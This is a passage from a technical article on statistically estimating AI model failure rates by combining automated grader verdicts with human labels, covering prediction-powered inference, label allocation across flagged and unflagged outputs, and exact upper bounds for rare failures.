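| Standard error, plain correction (λ = 1) | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| Standard error, best weight | 0.19 | 0.14 |

The best weight never does worse than human labels alone, because one possible weight is λ = 0, which uses only the human labels. It does better unless the correlation between the grader's scores and the human labels is zero. A grader that gave the opposite answer to every question would save as many labels as the original, with a weight of −0.31.

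### Estimating the weight from the same labels

The developer doesn't know Cov(H, G) and has to estimate it from human labels. *PPI++* estimates it from the same n labels used to estimate the failure rate. The claim that its intervals "always improve on classical intervals" relies on large-sample theory. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) analyzes what happens when the number of labels is limited.

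One consequence is a small bias. For 0/1 verdicts and a very large pool, their formula simplifies to −λ*(1 − 2p)/n. With 2,000 labels, the estimate averages 0.015 percentage points too low with the cheap grader and 0.032 points too low with the more expensive one. The bias arises because the errors in λ and in the bracket are linked. A sample with unusually many caught failures has too many flags and also gives too large a λ, so the estimate subtracts too much. A sample with unusually few gives too small a λ, so the estimate adds too little and is again too low.

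As Chaganty and colleagues note for their version of the estimator, this bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n while the standard error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. The bias therefore eventually stops mattering, though this can take thousands of labels when failures are rare. With 200 labels, the more expensive grader's estimate would average 0.68% instead of 1%.

Sample splitting removes the bias. The developer divides the labelled outputs into two random halves, estimates λ on the first half and uses it to compute the failure rate from the second. They then swap the halves and average the two results. Because each λ is estimated from labels that aren't used in the estimate it is applied to, it behaves like a weight fixed in advance. λ is noisier, however, because each half contains only about ten failures. Splitting raises the standard error from 0.137 to 0.155 points with the more expensive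 grader and from 0.190 to 0.195 with the cheaper one, according to Mani and colleagues' exact variance formula.

With 0/1 verdicts there is a simpler remedy, which survey statisticians call post-stratification. The developer works out the failure rate separately for the flagged and the unflagged outputs in the labelled sample, and weights each by its share of the pool. If 22 of the 70 flagged outputs and 2 of the 1,930 unflagged ones are failures, the estimate is

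2.88% × 22/70 + 97.12% × 2/1,930 = 1.01%.

This is the weighted estimator with every part of λ, including the variance of G, calculated from the labelled sample. It is unbiased without splitting as long as the sample contains at least one output from each group, because each group's labels are a random sample of that group.

A tuned estimator can also do worse than human labels alone. If the grader's verdicts are unrelated to the human ones, the best weight is zero, but the estimated weight is never exactly zero, so it adds noise. Mani and colleagues show that, with sample splitting, this noise multiplies the variance by 1 + 2/(n − 2), where n is the number of human labels. That is an increase of 11% at 20 labels and 0.1% at 2,000. For normally distributed scores, the split version beats human labels alone only if the correlation between grader and human scores exceeds 1/√(n/2 − 2), which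 is 0.35 at 20 labels and 0.03 at 2,000.

They also tested the method on protein data with predictions from AlphaFold, a model of protein structure. The predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with the measured values, yet the split version needed about 20 labels to improve on using the measurements alone. Large evaluations easily pass these thresholds, but they matter when a developer has a few dozen labels or divides a larger set among many categories of failure.

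### The ceiling on the saving

The label saving factor is how many times more human labels a human-only estimate would need for the same standard error. When the pool is much larger than the labelled sample, the variance at the best weight is Var(H)(1 − ρ²)/n. A human-only estimate from m labels has variance Var(H)/m. The two are equal when m = n/(1 − ρ²), so the factor is

1/(1 − ρ²).

The correction reduces the number of human labels needed by at most a factor of 1.38 with the cheap grader and 2.6 with the more expensive one, however many outputs are graded. With a pool of 100,000 outputs, the factors are 1.37 and 2.55. A factor of 2 requires a correlation of 0.71 between grader scores and human labels, a factor of 5 requires 0.89, and a factor of 10 requires 0.95.

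A better formula can't raise the limit on label savings either when the human and the grader both give verdicts of 0 or 1. Dorner and colleagues prove that, in this case, no unbiased estimator that uses only the verdicts has a smaller variance than the correction with the best weight. Chen and colleagues reach the same conclusion for large samples, and their proof explains why. The most useful quantity for the correction is an output's probability of failure given the grader's verdict. A 0/1 verdict allows only two such probabilities, and a single weight can fit both exactly. If the grader gives marks from 1 to 5, the probability may rise unevenly with the mark, and a curve can then do better than a single weight. Neither result covers estimators that also use the text of the outputs.

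In terms of the grader's error rates,

ρ² = θ(r − p)² / [(1 − θ)·p(1 − p)].

For rare failures this is close to the sensitivity multiplied by the precision, which is the share of flags that are real. The cheap grader has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a precision of 0.31, and their product is 0.28. Precision falls as failures become rarer, so the saving from the same grader depends heavily on the model it grades:

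| True failure rate | Factor, cheap grader | Factor, dearer grader |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.6 | 7.0 |
| 1% | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| 0.1% | 1.04 | 1.2 |

If a developer cuts a model's failure rate tenfold, most of the grader's saving in human labels therefore disappears, even if the grader's sensitivity and false positive rate stay the same.

### When the factor cannot exceed two

Dorner and colleagues use the ceiling to derive a limit that applies even when ρ is unknown. If the grader agrees with the human labels at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds, then ρ² is at most 1/2 and the label-saving factor is at most 2.

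The condition was meant for a new model that is better at a task than the older model grading it, but it is purely arithmetical, so it also applies to safety. If the model fails on a share θ of outputs, its success rate is 1 − θ, and the condition holds when the grader errs at least as often as the model fails. Even a highly capable grader can meet this condition when failures are rare.

If a grader does better than chance but makes at least as many errors as the model has failures, ρ² is at most 1/2. Suppose the model fails 1,000 times and the grader makes at least 1,000 errors. If the grader catches c failures, it misses 1,000 − c, so at least c of its errors are false flags. At most half of its flags are therefore correct, so its precision is at most 1/2. The bound on ρ² follows because, for graders better than chance, ρ² is never more than sensitivity times precision, and sensitivity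 is at most 1.

The cheap grader errs on 2.08% of outputs, which is more often than the model fails (1%), so the limit applies. The actual factor of 1.38 is well below it. The more expensive grader errs on only 0.545% of outputs, so the limit doesn't apply. For a grader that makes ε times as many errors as the model makes failures, with ε below 1, Dorner and colleagues give a looser limit of 2/ε. For the more expensive grader, this limit is 3.7 and the actual factor is 2.6.

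High agreement doesn't guarantee that the correction saves any labels. If people judged 1% of outputs to be failures, a grader that flagged a random 1% would agree with them on 98% of outputs and have no bias, but its correlation with their verdicts would be zero. The developer would still need as many labels as before, because they couldn't tell from the grader's scores that the bias is zero.

The saving is also very small when the grader makes the same mistakes as the model. Dorner and colleagues consider questions with two possible answers and a model that is right whenever its grader is right. When the model is wrong, the grader is wrong too and accepts the model's answer. The grader therefore misses every failure and flags only correct answers. In that case the factor is at most 1.125.

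The experiments used the leading models of 2023 and 2024. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, they graded models' published answers against another model's answers instead of the answer key. The best possible factor stayed below 2, often well below, for every evaluated model except the much weaker Llama-2-7B. It stayed under 2 even when GPT-4 (84% correct on MMLU) graded the weaker Llama-3-70B (79%), where the theorem's condition need not hold.

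GPT-4 was the grader on MT-Bench, where experts compare pairs of replies from six chatbots. The correction reduced the number of human labels needed by a factor close to 2 for some chatbots, but the factor never reached 2. Using the grader's probabilities instead of its yes/no verdicts raised this factor somewhat. On MMLU, with probabilities from Llama-3.1-405B, it slightly exceeded 2 for a model five percentage points less accurate than the grader, but stayed below 2 for Claude 3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5.

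Today's graders are far stronger than these, and their correlations on the same tests may well be higher. The theorem still applies to any of them whose error rate is as high as the evaluated model's failure rate.

### The best share of human labels for a fixed budget

The label saving factor ignores the cost of the grader. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* takes it into account and also lets the developer choose how many outputs to draw. Suppose every output goes to the grader, at a cost of c_g, and a random share π also goes to people, at a cost of c_h each. A budget B then pays for B/(c_g + π·c_h) outputs. Writing D for E[(H − G)²], the disagreement rate, the plain correction has a squared error of

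(c_g + π·c_h)·(Var(H) − D + D/π) / B.

After multiplying out, only two terms depend on π. One of them, π·c_h·(Var(H) − D), grows with the share that people label, and the other, c_g·D/π, shrinks. Their sum is smallest where they are equal, which gives the rule of Angelopoulos and colleagues:

π = √[ (c_g/c_h) · D/(Var(H) − D) ].

For the more expensive grader, c_g/c_h is 0.01, D is 0.00545 and Var(H) is 0.0099. The best share to label by hand is √(0.01 × 0.00545/0.00445), or about 11%. Labelling that share makes the squared error about 35% lower than if the developer spent the same money on human labels alone. Labelling 5% or 20% instead still lowers the squared error by 31% or 33%, respectively, so the exact share matters little.

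This rule assumes a weight of 1, and at that weight a developer who has only the cheap grader should still use human labels alone. Replacing G with 0.31·G lowers D from 0.0208 to 0.0072, which makes the cheap grader worth running.

| Design, each costing $10,000 | Share that people label | Outputs graded | Human labels | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 100% | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.22 |
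| Cheap grader, weight 0.31 | 2.3% | 86,100 | 1,980 | 0.19 |
| Dearer grader, weight 1 | 11.1% | 16,600 | 1,830 | 0.18 |
| Dearer grader, weight 0.66 | 7.8% | 22,700 | 1,770 | 0.15 |

The last design cuts the squared error by 52%, and a human-only estimate would need 2.07 times the budget to match it. The more expensive grader's savings factor is lower in money than in labels, where it is 2.6, because its scores use more than a tenth of the budget. The developer also gets a more accurate estimate by running this grader on only some of the 100,000 outputs, since scoring all of them would cost $5,000 and leave too little for human labels.

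The developer has to guess D and λ from an earlier evaluation or a small separate pilot. As with several graders, a poor guess makes the estimate less efficient but does not bias it.

### Savings measured in practice

Savings in published experiments have mostly been modest. The 7–13% cost reduction that Chaganty and colleagues found in 2018 corresponds to a label saving factor of 1.08 to 1.15. Noise in the human judgments sets a limit of its own, because even a perfect grader can't predict how one annotator will differ from the average. If γ is the variance between annotators on the same output divided by the variance between outputs, the factor is

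(1 + γ)/(1 − ρ² + γ),

where ρ is now the correlation with the average annotator. On most of their tasks γ was between 0.6 and 1.2. At γ = 1, a perfect grader would only halve the number of labels.

Noiseless annotators would have raised the factor to an estimated 1.42 to 1.69, and a perfect automatic score with the existing annotators would have raised it to an estimated 2.38 to 7.25. Asking annotators to correct a summary, instead of rating it from 1 to 3, cut γ to about a third of its previous value. In one test on the same summarising system, this change raised the factor from 1.06 to 1.15. It also changed what the evaluation measures from a rating to an amount of editing.

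Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025), in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, measured the saving with language-model graders. They estimated how often people prefer one chatbot's reply to another's, using about 33,000 human preferences from Chatbot Arena and 3,360 from MT-Bench. They calculated ρ², the share of human labels saved, for every pair of chatbots with at least 100 human labels, then averaged it over the pairs. Three of the graders were reward models, smaller models trained to score replies as people would.

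| Grader | Labels saved, Chatbot Arena | Labels saved, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 12.2% | 11.9% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 12.2% | 9.6% |
| GRM-2B | 10.6% | 5.7% |
| GRM-2B, fine-tuned | 17.1% | 10.9% |
| Skywork-8B | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| Skywork-8B, fine-tuned | 24.8% | 12.6% |

The best result, 24.8%, is a factor of 1.33. The researchers got it by fine-tuning the grader on human preferences, each time leaving out every comparison that involved one chatbot and then testing on that chatbot. A developer who has labels from earlier models and wants to evaluate a new one is in the same position. Fine-tuning helped much less on MT-Bench, which has about a tenth as many preferences.

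Zhou and colleagues also tested the predicted saving. They redrew samples of human labels 1,000 times for each pair of chatbots and compared the resulting estimates with the average of all the labels for that pair. The error fell with the number of labels almost exactly as predicted from ρ², and estimating the weight from the same labels caused no visible bias. This supports the prediction for preferences, where each chatbot wins a substantial share of comparisons, but it is weak evidence for failure rates of 1% or less. The predicted savings may also be slightly too high, because a squared correlation calculated from about 100 labels is on average roughly one percentage point above its true value.

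People often disagree about which of two replies is better, so a grader can probably save more labels on a clearly defined failure than on preferences. Wan and colleagues collected human labels on 1,040 replies to harmful requests, which allow a rough comparison. Based on their counts of misses and false flags, the ceiling is 2.7 for Llama Guard 3, 2.0 for matching refusal phrases, 1.8 for the HarmBench classifier and 1.04 for OpenAI Moderation. OpenAI Moderation had the smallest bias of the four but would save almost nothing. These ceilings rest on only 48 harmful replies. If Llama Guard 3 kept the same error rates on traffic with a failure rate of 1% instead of 4.6%, its ceiling would be about 1.4.

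Zhou and colleagues recommend estimating ρ² from a small set of human labels before deciding whether to use a grader. For preferences, a few hundred labels are enough to tell a saving of 10% from one of 50%. At a failure rate of 1%, 200 random labels contain about two failures, which is too few to estimate the grader's sensitivity or the saving. A developer then has to plan the budget using labels from earlier evaluations, or find a way to show people more of the likely failures.

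## Choosing which outputs humans grade

If the developer draws 2,000 outputs uniformly at random for human review, the automated grader will have flagged only about 58 of them, although nine in ten failures are among flagged outputs. Of the other 1,942 or so, all but about two will be harmless. The developer can learn far more from the same number of labels by giving some outputs a higher chance of review than others.

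### Unequal chances leave the average unchanged

Let π(x) be the probability that output x is chosen for human grading. The earlier proof that the correction is unbiased applies to each output separately, so it still holds when π(x) differs between outputs, as long as the developer knows every π(x) and none is zero. The developer can base π(x) on anything known before the toss, such as the grader's verdict, its stated confidence or the topic of the prompt.

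The variance formula also keeps its form:

Var(θ̂) = (1/N) [ Var(H) + E[(H − G)²·(1/π(x) − 1)] ].

A disagreement between the grader and a human adds more variance to the estimated failure rate when the output had a lower chance of human review. The developer should therefore give high chances of review to the outputs that the grader is most likely to have misjudged.

### The square-root rule

Let u(x) be the grader's expected squared error on outputs like x, and let π(x) be the probability that a human grades x. For 0/1 verdicts, u(x) is the probability that a human would disagree with the grader. How the developer spreads a fixed number of labels affects the variance of the estimate only through the average of u(x)/π(x).

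Raising π(x) slightly reduces u(x)/π(x) at a rate of u(x)/π(x)². If this rate were higher for one output than for another, the developer could lower the variance by moving some probability from the second to the first. At the optimum, the rate is therefore the same for every output, which gives

π(x) = γ·√u(x),

where γ scales the probabilities to the budget. Zrnic and Candès derive this rule. An output that the grader is 100 times as likely to misjudge gets 10 times the chance of review.

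A probability can't exceed 1, so Angelopoulos and colleagues cap the rule at min(γ·√u(x), 1) and always send the most doubtful outputs to people. They also set γ by price. If no output reaches the cap, the best value is

γ = √[ (c_g/c_h) / (Var(H) − E[u(x)]) ],

which reduces to their rule for a fixed share of human labels when u(x) is the same everywhere. With the cap, they find the best threshold by a simple numerical search.

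In the running example, people disagree with the automated grader on 68.75% of flagged outputs and 0.10% of unflagged ones. The square roots of these rates are 0.83 and 0.032, so a flagged output should be about 26 times as likely to go to a person. With 2,000 labels, people check 30% of the flagged outputs (about 870) and 1.2% of the unflagged ones (about 1,130). The standard error of the plain correction falls from 0.32 percentage points to 0.12. A false flag that a person checks now has a value of about −2.3 instead of −49, because people check 30% of the flags.

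### Splitting 2,000 labels between flagged and unflagged outputs

The developer can improve on this by using the grader's verdicts only to sort the outputs into groups, or strata. As in post-stratification, they weight each stratum's failure rate by its share of the pool, but they decide in advance how many outputs to draw at random from each stratum.

In a group with failure rate q, the labels have variance q(1 − q). The square-root rule then says that each group's number of labels should be proportional to its size times √(q(1 − q)), which survey statisticians call Neyman allocation:

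- Flagged: 2,880 × √(0.3125 × 0.6875) ≈ 1,335
- Unflagged: 97,120 × √(0.00103 × 0.99897) ≈ 3,115

The flagged group should therefore get 30% of the labels, or 600 of the 2,000.

| Flagged outputs labelled | Unflagged outputs labelled | Standard error, in points | Labels a human-only estimate would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 (uniform selection) | 1,942 | 0.19 | 2,700 |
| 300 | 1,700 | 0.11 | 8,300 |
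| 600 | 1,400 | 0.10 | 9,700 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.11 | 8,400 |
| 1,800 | 200 | 0.22 | 2,000 |

The best split gives an estimate as precise as almost five times as many uniformly chosen labels would. The exact split hardly matters between 300 and 1,000 flagged outputs, but at 1,800 the gain is gone.

The factor-of-two limit applies to uniformly chosen labels, so this result doesn't contradict it. With uniform selection, the 58 flagged outputs cause 86% of the variance that comes from labelling only a sample. Moving 542 labels from the unflagged group to the flagged group cuts the flagged group's contribution to about a thirteenth of what it was and raises the unflagged group's by only 40%. The developer gains more from the same verdicts by using them to choose which outputs to label.

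With the more expensive grader, the best split is about 470 flagged outputs and 1,530 unflagged ones. This gives a standard error of 0.07 points, and a human-only estimate would need ten times as many labels to match it. But grading all 100,000 outputs with this grader costs $5,000. Under a total budget of $10,000, the price-based rule calls for about 42,500 automated grades and 1,575 human labels, which gives a standard error of 0.08 points. Uniform selection gave 0.15 points for the same budget.

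With the best split of labels for the cheap grader, about three quarters of the labelling variance comes from the unflagged group. The 1,400 labels in that group contain only 1.4 failures on average, and each failure moves the estimate by 0.07 percentage points. With so few failures, the usual 95% interval can be unreliable.

### Why reviewing only flagged outputs fails

If humans grade only flagged outputs because that is where they find failures, the estimate averages 0.90% instead of the true 1%, as noted earlier. With 2,000 labels, its 95% interval is about 0.83% to 0.97%, which is narrow but excludes the true rate.

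Labels on flagged outputs can't show how many failures the grader missed, even if people label every flagged output. If the grader had missed 1,000 failures instead of 100, people would see the same flagged outputs and give them the same labels, but the true rate would be 1.9%. Labelling 1,400 random unflagged outputs would help, because they would contain about 14 failures if the grader had missed 1,000, but only one or two if it had missed 100.

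Labels left over from a moderation queue often have this flaw. *proxymate* (Darmon, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes a software package that Meta uses to check proxy measurements against trusted ones. The package first checks whether the labelled sample represents the population, since a review queue can over-represent flagged content. If the organisation set the selection probabilities itself, the weights used to correct the sample are right by construction. If nobody recorded how items entered the queue, analysts must estimate the probabilities from the items' features, and the correction is only as good as those estimates. In a case study of a scam classifier, the sample differed too much from the population for reweighting to correct fully.

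### A confident grader can hide its own mistakes

The square-root rule needs u(x), which the developer doesn't know, so it is commonly estimated from the grader's confidence. If the grader gives an output a failure probability of g, and a fraction g of outputs with that score fail, then u(x) is g(1 − g). But when the grader is confidently wrong about an output, g(1 − g) is small, so the rule is unlikely to select that output for human grading, even though these are the outputs people most need to see.

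Suppose the grader assigns such high confidence to 40 of its 100 missed failures that each has a 0.0001 probability of being selected for human grading. If a person grades one of them, it counts as 10,000 failures and adds 10 percentage points to the estimate. In about 249 of every 250 evaluations, nobody grades any of them, and the estimate averages 0.96%. The estimator is still unbiased, but only because the remaining evaluation overestimates the failure rate by about ten points. These 40 outputs alone give the estimate a standard error of 0.63 points. The labels from a typical evaluation would not reveal the problem.

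Real models make such errors. *Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) used a dataset of 142,404 card transactions, of which 223 were fraudulent. The initial model gave 39 of the fraudulent transactions a fraud probability below 1%.

*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured how much harm overconfidence does. The researchers used data that humans had already fully labeled, and revealed only the labels each method selected. One dataset covered 19 question-answering systems, each with 1,000 answers that people had judged as supported or unsupported by the cited evidence. The researchers sorted each system's answers into ten strata by automatic score and revealed 250 labels. They compared allocating these labels in proportion to stratum size with allocating them according to the uncertainty that the scores implied.

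The uncertainty-based split lowered the squared error for 13 of the 19 systems. Its effect ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the automatic scorer gave every answer in the top stratum a near-certain probability of being supported, but people judged only 77% of them to be supported. The split cut that stratum from 25 human labels to five. In the best case, human labels didn't vary within the five lowest strata, so those labels were better used elsewhere. When the researchers made the scores artificially more confident, the error rose in 26 of 27 configurations across all their datasets, and when they made the scores less confident, it fell in 20.

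The choice of formula can also give unflagged outputs too few labels, even if the grader's probabilities are accurate. For yes/no labels, Zrnic and Candès measure uncertainty as 2·min(g, 1 − g) and make π(x) proportional to it. When g is small, this score is proportional to g instead of √g. If g equals the true failure rate in each group of the running example, the formula assigns 1,800 labels to flagged outputs and 200 to unflagged ones. The last row of the table shows this allocation, with which the grader saves nothing.

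### Floors and mixing with uniform selection

Zrnic and Candès don't use that score on its own. They mix it with uniform selection:

π_mix(x) = (1 − τ)·π(x) + τ·n/N.

The developer can tune τ on past data. Without such data, τ = 0.5 is the default in the version that labels outputs one at a time. This gives every output at least half the chance of being selected that it would have under uniform selection. In the running example, that minimum chance is 1%, so no disagreement can count for more than 100 outputs.

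This protection adds little error to the best split. Mixing that split half and half with uniform selection gives 329 flagged and 1,671 unflagged labels, and raises the standard error from 0.101 to 0.107 points. Mixing the poor split of 1,800 flagged and 200 unflagged labels in the same way lowers the standard error from 0.22 to 0.11 points.

In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) use the data to choose the mixture of uniform and uncertainty-based selection. People first label every output in a "burn-in" sample, which the method uses to estimate where the model errs. It then searches for the mixture with the lowest variance, assuming that these error estimates could be wrong by some amount. The larger that amount, the closer the selection comes to uniform. If the method identifies the best mixture accurately, it never does worse in large samples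 than either type of selection alone.

The researchers tested it on three text-annotation tasks, using GPT-4o's labels and stated confidence. Selecting by confidence alone often gave wide intervals, but the robust version was essentially never worse than either alternative. The guarantee depends on estimating the errors well, and the method is sensitive to how much error it allows for.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pinterest has used a floor in daily production for over a year to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. Pinterest samples each item with a weight equal to the item's views times (s + ε), where s is a risk score from existing safety models and ε is a small positive constant, added so that low-scoring items can still be sampled.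 New items without a score get the day's median score. If the risk scores become less accurate, the confidence intervals can widen, but reweighting the sampled items prevents the selection from biasing the estimate. The labels come from a language model that experts check, and reweighting doesn't remove that model's errors.

To find good settings for a new policy, Dobi and colleagues run a pilot with and without the risk score. They then increase the score's influence to find more violations, as long as the "effective sample size" stays above a target. This is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. It falls when a few labels carry very large weights, which makes it useful for detecting extreme weights, but it doesn't measure precision. In the running example, the best split has an effective sample size of about 1,480, although its 2,000 labels give the same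 precision as 9,700 labels chosen uniformly at random.

A simpler safeguard is to give every output the same substantial chance of review. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which the labeller, GPT-5.6 Luna, labels 81.56% of sessions correctly. Each session has a 10% chance of being checked against its true label. This rules out extreme weights but gives up the gain from reviewing doubtful outputs more often.

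### Learning where the grader errs

A developer who has evaluated earlier models can use the labels from those evaluations to estimate u(x). If the new model fails in different ways, the selection will be less efficient but the estimate will remain unbiased. Angelopoulos and colleagues tried this on Chatbot Arena. They estimated how often GPT-4's replies beat Claude 2.1's, using a selection rule based on comparisons between other models. To reach a typical error of five percentage points, they needed about 40% of the budget that the expensive rater alone would have required. On a subset containing only the easiest and hardest comparisons, they needed about 50%. The expensive rater was a majority vote of ten Gemini 1.5 Flash judgments, so the experiment is weak evidence about human labels.

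Without earlier data, they had the expensive rater label the first 200 items and used those labels to set the rule, and the gains were smaller. On a question-answering dataset with human labels, choosing items by uncertainty was only slightly better than giving every item the same chance of selection. A rule based on the grader's actual errors often did much better, which suggests that poor uncertainty estimates limited the gain.

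A pilot can also introduce bias if its results influence how many more labels each group gets. Suppose the developer labels 280 unflagged outputs and buys another 1,120 labels for that group only if the pilot finds a failure. Three times out of four, the pilot finds none and the developer records a rate of zero for the group. When it finds one, the extra labels usually lower the estimated rate. The pooled failure rate among unflagged outputs then averages 0.04% instead of 0.10%, and the overall estimate averages 0.94%.

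Liu and colleagues observed this effect when they used a pilot to set later label counts and then averaged all the labels in each group. Across the 19 question-answering systems, the bias reached 1.83 percentage points, and the nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 75% to 91% of the time. The developer can avoid the bias by counting the pilot's outputs as known and using only the later labels to estimate the rest of each group. Every group then needs some later labels, whatever the pilot found. This approach is noisier. Its squared error was about 19% higher than that of averaging all the labels, even when the pilot didn't change how the labels were split among groups.

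### Adapting after every label

Adaptive selection updates the rule continuously instead of once after a pilot. Zrnic and Candès let π(x) and the prediction for each output depend on the labels collected so far, but not on that output's own label. Each coin toss still has a known probability given everything before it, so every Z still has the right average. The developer can therefore retrain the grader during the evaluation, as long as each output keeps the score and probability it had when its coin was tossed.

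Wu and colleagues go further and choose each output from the whole unlabelled pool, so an output passed over at one step can still be selected later. At each step, they add up the known labels and the model's predictions for the remaining outputs, then add the newly labelled output's error divided by its chance of being chosen at that step. Dividing this total by N gives an unbiased estimate of the failure rate, and they average the estimates over all steps. Half of the selection probability at each step is spread evenly across the unlabelled outputs, which keeps any output's chance of being chosen from becoming too small.

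They tested the method on eight datasets, but left the card-fraud data out of the efficiency comparison because intervals there too often missed the true rate. On the other seven, choosing from the whole pool usually gave more precise estimates than deciding on outputs in a fixed order. It did better than uniform selection that used no model on five datasets and worse on two, at every budget tested. It also did worse than prediction-powered inference with uniform selection on three datasets.

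On those three datasets, updating the model after each label tended to make its predictions worse. When the researchers kept the original model throughout, their method then did better than prediction-powered inference on all three. On the three datasets where updating had improved the predictions, keeping the original model removed the method's advantage. A developer who retrains a grader on a few labels during an evaluation should therefore check that the grader's predictions are improving.

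*Prediction-Powered E-Values* (Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert, 2025) uses adaptive selection in tests that remain valid whenever the evaluator stops. Each test keeps a running score of the evidence against a proposed failure rate and multiplies it by a factor after each output. If the factor computed from a full set of human labels always lies between a and b, the corrected factor is never negative as long as π(x) is at least 1 − a/b. The proof therefore depends on this floor. To lower it, the evaluator has to keep a and b closer together, which means each output changes the evidence less.

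### When unequal selection is worth the trouble

The gain depends on how much √u(x) varies between outputs. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) gives an example with 1,000 outputs in two equal groups. The grader's scores explain 80% of the variance in human ratings in the first group and 30% in the second. To match the precision of 200 human ratings, the best design needs 94 ratings, with 33 in the first group and 61 in the second. A design that puts 150 ratings in the first group, where the grader is more reliable, needs 195 in total.

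That comparison is with a poor split. By the same formula, selecting outputs with the same probability in both groups needs about 101 ratings, so the best design saves only 7%. Kim finds savings of up to 12.9% when the grader is much better in one group than in the other, and barely 2% when the difference is moderate. In the 94-rating example, the square root of the unexplained variance differs between the groups by a factor of less than two. In the running example, √(q(1 − q)) differs by a factor of 14, because nearly all unflagged outputs are harmless while the flagged ones are a mix of harmful and harmless.

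Balancing the sample across groups can already help. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) combines strata with the usual correction and reports much narrower intervals than human labels alone or the unstratified version. Liu and colleagues sorted outputs into ten strata by score and sampled each in proportion to its size. They found that even the best linear correction within the strata then reduced the squared error by only another 1% to 5%. The robust method of Li, Zrnic and Candès beat the same method with uniform selection for 18 of the 19 question-answering systems, but it beat this simple stratified average for only four.

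Liu and colleagues also warn that estimating each system's rate more accurately doesn't guarantee a better ranking. With 250 labels per system, the uncertainty-based split gave more accurate estimates for most systems, but it identified the best system in 97.2% of trials, compared with 99.1% for the proportional split. They recommend starting with proportional sampling within score strata. That is sensible for outcomes as common as those they studied, but at a 1% failure rate it would lose most of the gain. In the running example, a proportional split assigns 58 labels to flagged outputs and gives a standard error of 0.19 points, almost twice that of the best split.

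## Very rare failures and honest intervals

Under the best split of the 2,000 human labels, the 600 flagged outputs contain about 188 failures, plenty for the usual formulas, but the 1,400 unflagged outputs contain 1.4 on average, which is far too few.

### When the sample contains no missed failure

Of the 97,120 unflagged outputs, 100 (0.103%) are failures. The probability that a random sample of 1,400 unflagged outputs contains no failures is (1 − 0.00103)^1,400, or about 0.24. Each failure in the sample adds 0.07 percentage points to the estimated rate of missed failures, whose true value is 0.10%.

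| Missed failures found | Probability | Estimated rate of missed failures, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24% | 0 |
| 1 | 34% | 0.07 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.14 |
| 3 or more | 18% | 0.21 or more |

These estimates average 0.10 points, so the estimator is unbiased. But 58% of evaluations give too low a figure, and nearly a quarter suggest that the grader misses no failures.

Suppose people find 188 failures among the 600 flagged outputs and none among the 1,400 unflagged ones. The estimate is 2.88% × 188/600 = 0.90%. The standard error of the unflagged part is calculated from the variation among its labels, so it is zero because all 1,400 labels are 0. The normal 95% interval, 0.80% to 1.01%, therefore reflects only the uncertainty about the flagged outputs, as if the developer knew that the grader had missed nothing. When a sample contains no failures among the unflagged outputs, the interval contains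 the true rate only about 55% of the time, compared with about 89% over all possible samples.

An exact upper bound avoids this. If a share q of unflagged outputs were failures, the chance of finding none in 1,400 would be (1 − q)^1,400. This chance falls to 5% at

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/1,400) = 0.214%,

so the developer can say with 95% confidence that q is no higher. (A common shortcut is 3/n, which gives the same figure.) Multiplying by the group's share of the pool, 97.12%, gives 0.21 percentage points. Adding that to the flagged part gives 1.11%.

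This sum still treats the flagged part as exact. To allow for error in both parts, the developer can give each half of the 5% risk. The flagged part is then at most 1.01% and the missed failures at most 0.26 points, for a total of at most 1.27%. Both bounds hold in at least 95% of evaluations, so the bound on the total has at least 95% confidence.

The 3/n shortcut also gives the number of labels needed to confirm a very low failure rate. OpenAI's monitor flagged GPT-6 Astra on 34 of 54,218 coding tasks (0.063%). To show with 95% confidence that the monitor had missed no more failures than it flagged, people would have to check about 4,800 random unflagged tasks and find no failures. Lowering the upper bound to 0.01% would take 30,000 checks, which would cost $150,000 at the running example's prices.

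In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) describe the same problem at far lower rates. They estimate the probability that a small language model will produce a particular next token, which ranges from one in a billion to one in 100,000. Some existing methods are unbiased in principle but often find no input that triggers the token, so they return zero. Parulekar and Liu score the methods with a penalty that can be heavier for underestimates than for overestimates. When underestimates are penalized much more heavily, a method that tends to overestimate can score better than a less biased one. A developer who would lose more by overlooking failures than by raising a false alarm has a similar reason to base the release decision on the upper bound.

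### Negative estimates

The plain correction can give a negative failure rate because it subtracts the false flags that people find. The stratified estimate is a weighted average of shares, so it can't fall below zero. Suppose the developer runs the cheap grader on a model whose true failure rate is 0.1%, and it flags 2.09% of the 100,000 outputs. A random sample of 2,000 labeled outputs contains about 40 false flags, each of which lowers the estimate by 0.05 points. If the sample contains at least 42 false flags and no missed failures, the estimate is negative. The standard error is 0.31 points, about three times the true rate, and almost 40% of evaluations give a negative estimate.

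Replacing every negative estimate with zero, or clipping, reintroduces bias. It shrinks the errors on the low side but not those on the high side, so the average estimate rises from 0.10% to about 0.18%. For a single published figure, zero is still closer to the truth than a negative number. But when the developer averages clipped estimates over many months, models or categories of failure, the errors no longer cancel, so the developer should keep the unclipped values for averaging.

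Clipping an interval does no such harm. Lee and colleagues clip their intervals at 0 and 1 in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. The true rate always lies in that range, so the clipped interval contains it exactly as often as the full one.

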